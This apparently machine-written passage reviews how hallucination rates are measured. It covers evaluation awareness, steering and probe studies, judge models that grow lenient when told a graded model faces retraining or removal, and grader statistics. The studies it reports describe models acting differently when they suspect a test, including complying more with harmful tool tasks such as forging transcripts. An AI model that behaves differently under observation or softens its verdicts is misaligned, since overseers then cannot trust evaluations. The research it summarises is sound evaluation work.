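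Comparing one model at two settings removes most of these differences. Jackson and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Its accuracy was 61% and its index 37 at the higher level, compared with 60% and 35 at the lower. The extra effort seems to have produced about one more right answer and one fewer wrong answer per 100 questions, though rounding could account for much of this gain.

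According to Voss, a survey by the marketing firm First Page Sage found that platforms that declined to answer more often also hallucinated less overall. This is consistent with the idea that differences in willingness to answer explain much of the variation between products, but it doesn't show how many user tasks the platforms completed.

The training experiments by Wei and colleagues come closer to separating the two effects because they started with the same model. For Llama 3.1 8B, scoring abstention above a wrong answer prevented far more errors than supplying documents did, but only the documents increased the number of questions it answered correctly.

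## How test conditions and graders shift the figures

Every hallucination rate depends on how a model behaved in a test and how someone graded its answers. Models can often tell when they are being tested. In some experiments this recognition, or something closely tied to it, changed how readily they carried out harmful requests. Researchers know much less about how it affects factual accuracy. Grading errors are a more immediate problem for measuring hallucination, because they can make a useless constraint appear to work.

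### Four ways to study evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested rather than used. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied it in the simplest way, by asking 37 open models to classify 500 chat transcripts as tests or real use. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. Instruction tuning raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger added about 0.07.

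Researchers can also search a model's reasoning for remarks such as "Perhaps the user is testing my compliance". *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports such remarks in 13% to 52% of responses to harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used prompts from an honesty test and reports no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The second study told its judge model to choose the lower score when in doubt, which may explain part of the gap.

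A probe looks for recognition that the model doesn't put into words. It is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers computed at each layer. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". If $h_i^{\text{use}}$ and $h_i^{\text{test}}$ are the activity at the end of the two prompts in pair $i$, the probe's direction $v$ and its score for a new prompt $x$ are

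$$v=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\bigl(h_i^{\text{use}}-h_i^{\text{test}}\bigr),\qquad \text{score}(x)=\frac{h(x)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A low probe score suggests that a prompt is a test. At the best layer, the probe separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. But a prompt's score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for four of the six models a random direction was a better predictor.

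Researchers steer a model to find out whether recognising a test changes what it does, which a probe alone can't show. They add a multiple of the probe's direction to the model's activations as it writes, or edit its weights to similar effect, and see whether its behaviour changes.

### An uneven effect on harmful tasks

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (also titled *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*).

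1. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair mentioned a plausible website or organisation, and the other an obviously made-up one.
2. A judge model marked the passages in each model's reasoning that mentioned a possible test.
3. They trained a probe to separate these passages from ordinary reasoning. It classified 93% to 95% of new passages correctly.
4. They found the 800 rows of the model's weights most closely aligned with the probe's direction, then added or subtracted a multiple of that direction.

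The edits changed the models' reasoning as intended. QwQ-32B, for example, originally showed awareness of a test on 17.7% of the requests. That share rose to 57.9% after steering towards awareness and fell to 0.8% after steering away from it.

Abdelnabi and Salem then gave the models 150 pairs of harmful tasks that required a software tool, such as forging an academic transcript from Stanford University and forging one from "Test University". They counted a task as carried out if the model called the tool.

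| Model and institution | Unmodified | Steered away from awareness | Steered towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ, made up | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3, real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3, made up | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, made up | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

All three models carried out more harmful tasks, not fewer, when steered towards awareness of being tested, although the increase was small for Qwen3. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that the models may try to please the examiner or assume that the tasks have no real consequences. Steering away from awareness made QwQ and R1-Distill-Qwen less compliant, but it roughly doubled Qwen3's compliance.

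The effect also depended on the grading. Steering made no significant difference when a judge model decided whether the task had been done, either on the original requests or on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Qwen3 complied at least slightly more after edits in either direction, so some of its change may come from the editing itself. Random edits of the same size would help separate that from the effect of the direction.

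### Awareness and refusal share some machinery

A direction that represents "this is a test" may overlap with one that makes the model refuse, in which case steering changes both. To examine this overlap, Feng and colleagues looked for individual neurons whose activity differed in sentences that mentioned a test. They then fixed these neurons at their average activity in other sentences. Fixing 5,000 of a model's 1.8 million neurons cut stated awareness of being tested to 1.4% or less in every combination of model and benchmark.

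Fixing 30,000 neurons also made QwQ refuse fewer harmful requests in cases where it never mentioned a test, with or without the change. Its refusal rate on these requests fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, but only to 54.5% when random neurons were fixed instead.

To find out how much of the drop came from the overlap, they repeated the experiment while protecting the model's refusal direction. If $\Delta$ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction with length 1, they applied only

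$$\Delta-(\hat r\cdot\Delta)\,\hat r$$

which removes the part of the change that lies along $\hat r$. The overlap accounted for about half of the drop in refusals. The missing remarks explained only 4% to 10%, and that share could be zero. The remaining 39% to 47% is an upper limit on the effect of unstated awareness, because it includes any other internal changes.

Other work also suggests that a model's remark that it is being tested has little effect on its answers. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks often accompany safer behaviour across models. But when Knecht and colleagues inserted such remarks into the reasoning of open models or removed them, the answers changed little, if at all. Both results make sense if an obviously harmful request tends to prompt both the remark and the refusal.

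What researchers tell a model about its situation can also change its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response reduced compliance to 13.2%, and telling them the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. If the models behaved better only when they expected a test, telling them the situation was real should have increased compliance. Perhaps either statement makes the request seem more serious.

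### Recognising a test or its format

Benchmark questions often look different from ordinary messages, so a probe meant to detect tests may detect their layout instead of their purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by rewriting users' messages as benchmark items, such as multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often two probes classified each kind of prompt as a test.

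| Prompt | Probe trained on benchmarks and chats | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompts in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe, which follows the usual method, responded almost entirely to format. Making users' messages more formal without adding the benchmark layout had practically no effect. The second probe did much better, but all the conversational test prompts came from one dataset. The probe may have learned to recognise that dataset, which weakens the evidence that the model represents the purpose of a prompt. Devbunova claims only that the usual probes can't establish evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

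The same problem appears when models themselves classify prompts. Nayan and colleagues found that the AUROC of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.68 on ordinary transcripts to 0.51, close to chance, on Devbunova's prompts. The best model reached only 0.62.

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models in the system prompt that they were in real use, then asked whether they were in an evaluation. The models still answered yes 15% to 55% of the time. Writing in the style of an AI researcher made that answer more common, whatever the system prompt said. However, the models were in fact being tested, and asking the question may itself suggest a test.

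Reasoning models were 9 to 31 percentage points more likely than their non-reasoning counterparts to say they were being evaluated. Nayan and colleagues measured how well models distinguished tests from real use, and found almost no benefit from reasoning. These findings are compatible, because a model can say more often that it is being tested, whatever the prompt, without being any better at identifying which prompts are tests.

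### What this implies for factual accuracy

Nearly all of this evidence concerns refusals and other safety behaviour, which a model can change without gaining any knowledge. A model that recognises a test still can't recall a fact it never learned, such as a person's birthday, but it might change its threshold for answering. It might guess, because most exams reward guessing, or it might abstain more if its training included tests for hallucination. Its coverage and error rate on the benchmark would then differ from those in ordinary use, but we can't infer the direction from studies of refusals.

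Feng and colleagues provide some direct evidence on accuracy, because they also ran QwQ on three general benchmarks with 30,000 neurons fixed.

| Benchmark | Unmodified | Awareness neurons fixed | Random neurons fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.0% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.0% | 83.9% | 86.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.7% | 86.2% | 84.7% |

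There is no sign of a large effect, but with 100 items per benchmark and two runs, a change of a few points would be hard to detect. The researchers had also used harmful requests to find these neurons, and a model may not react to a mathematics problem as it does to a safety test. The scores don't measure abstention or calibration, and they give no reason to adjust a published hallucination rate up or down for evaluation awareness.

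### Judges who know what depends on the verdict

Context can also affect the model that grades the answers. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judge models mark the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four system prompts, producing 18,240 verdicts. One prompt mentioned no consequences. Each of the others stated one: a model would be retrained for low scores, permanently removed for low scores, or released to millions of users for high scores.

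The judges changed their verdicts most on subtly harmful responses. These are the shares they marked unsafe for HarmBench requests.

| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Removal | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The largest shift, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came with the prospect of wide release, which ought to make a judge stricter if anything.

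The wider results are less consistent than the paper suggests. Across all kinds of response to HarmBench requests, the share marked unsafe fell in 30 of 36 comparisons and rose in three. On WildGuard, a second safety benchmark, it fell in 16 and rose in 13. The paper reports average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two benchmarks, but its detailed results give averages of 0.3 to 2.6. Some of the leniency was an improvement, as Qwen2.5 marked 10.0% of the properly safe HarmBench responses as unsafe without a stated consequence and 7.3% with one.

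Gupta, Nair and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for references to the consequences and found none in 4,560 verdicts. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal the bias. But their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". A few of these would probably appear by chance in so many discussions of harmful content, so the search may have failed.

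These verdicts were mostly about safety. A judge comparing a date with an answer key has less room to be lenient, but deciding whether a source supports a claim involves more borderline cases. As a precaution, researchers can easily avoid telling the judge what depends on its verdict or which answers came from the constrained model.

The choice of grader can matter even more than the grader's instructions. Nayan and colleagues graded their models' responses to harmful requests with both a keyword search and a judge model. Among 140 comparisons, the keyword search found one significant effect of wording and the judge model found 21. The judge model wasn't necessarily right, but a study that used only the keyword search would have reported almost no significant effects.

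### Errors in the answer key and the grading

Even a perfect grader will mark some answers incorrectly if the answer key contains errors. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong. GPT-5 Thinking with web search made roughly five errors per 100 questions, and as many as three of those could be due to mistakes in the key.

Errors in the reference answers matter most for models with very low hallucination rates. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and two wrong, and abstains on 38. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 40 questions it didn't get right, or 5%. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, graders mark about 1.8 of its right answers as wrong, and the measured rate rises to about 9%.

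For a grader's mistakes, let $\pi$ be the true share of wrong answers, $s$ the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of right answers that it marks wrong. The measured error rate is

$$m=s\pi+f(1-\pi)$$

In the test on Singapore government documents, the automated fact-checker accepted 59% of the answers that were mostly incorrect, so $s$, the share of such answers it flagged, was only 0.41. If a checker with this $s$ never flagged a right answer, it would measure a true error rate of 30% as about 12%.

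Suppose a grader marks a fraction $s$ of wrong answers and a fraction $f$ of correct answers as wrong. If $s$ and $f$ are the same with and without a constraint, the measured difference in error rates is the true difference multiplied by $s-f$. With $s=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, a true fall from 10% to 7% is measured as a fall from 13.5% to about 11%. The distortion is worse if the constraint changes how well the grader works. For example, a brevity instruction might leave the true error rate at 10% but make answers easier to grade, so that $f$ drops from 0.05 to 0.02. The measured rate would then fall from 13.5% to 10.8%, and researchers would report an improvement that didn't happen.

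A grader can agree with people most of the time and still miss every error. If 90% of the answers are right, a grader that marks everything right agrees with people 90% of the time. The *HALLUHARD* judge agreed with people on 88% of decisions about whether claims were supported, and the *AbstentionBench* judge agreed on 88% of decisions about whether models had abstained. That is good enough to detect large differences, but not to rank models a few points apart.

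### Designing a sound comparison

A study of whether a constraint reduces hallucination needs several checks.

- Use the same model and the same questions with and without the constraint. For an added sentence, include an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a control.
- Report coverage beside the error rate, and make the model answer every question in a separate run.
- Include both answerable and unanswerable questions.
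- Write some questions as ordinary users would, in case the benchmark format affects the result.
- Ask each question several times, even at a temperature of zero.
- Have people check a sample of grades from both conditions without knowing which is which. The sample should include answers that the grader marked right, to show how many errors it missed.

The study also needs enough questions. Suppose the constraint lowers the share of wrong answers from $p_1=10\%$ to $p_2=7\%$, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. If each condition uses different questions, the number needed in each is roughly

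$$n=\frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 1{,}350$$

where 7.85 is $(1.96+0.84)^2$, from the significance level and the chance of detection. Using the same questions in both conditions usually requires far fewer. If the constraint corrects a share $b$ of all answers and spoils a share $c$, the number is about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}$$

| Design | Questions needed |
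|---|---|
| Same questions, 4% corrected and 1% spoiled | about 440 |
| Same questions, 6% corrected and 3% spoiled | about 785 |
| Different questions, perfect grader | about 1,350 per condition |
| Different questions, grader with $s=0.9$ and $f=0.05$ | about 2,590 per condition |

Many of the experiments on constraints used 200 questions or fewer. With 100 different questions in each condition, a gap of at least three wrong answers would appear about half the time even if the constraint did nothing. Asking each question five times would make the result for those questions steadier, but it wouldn't be equivalent to asking 500 different questions.
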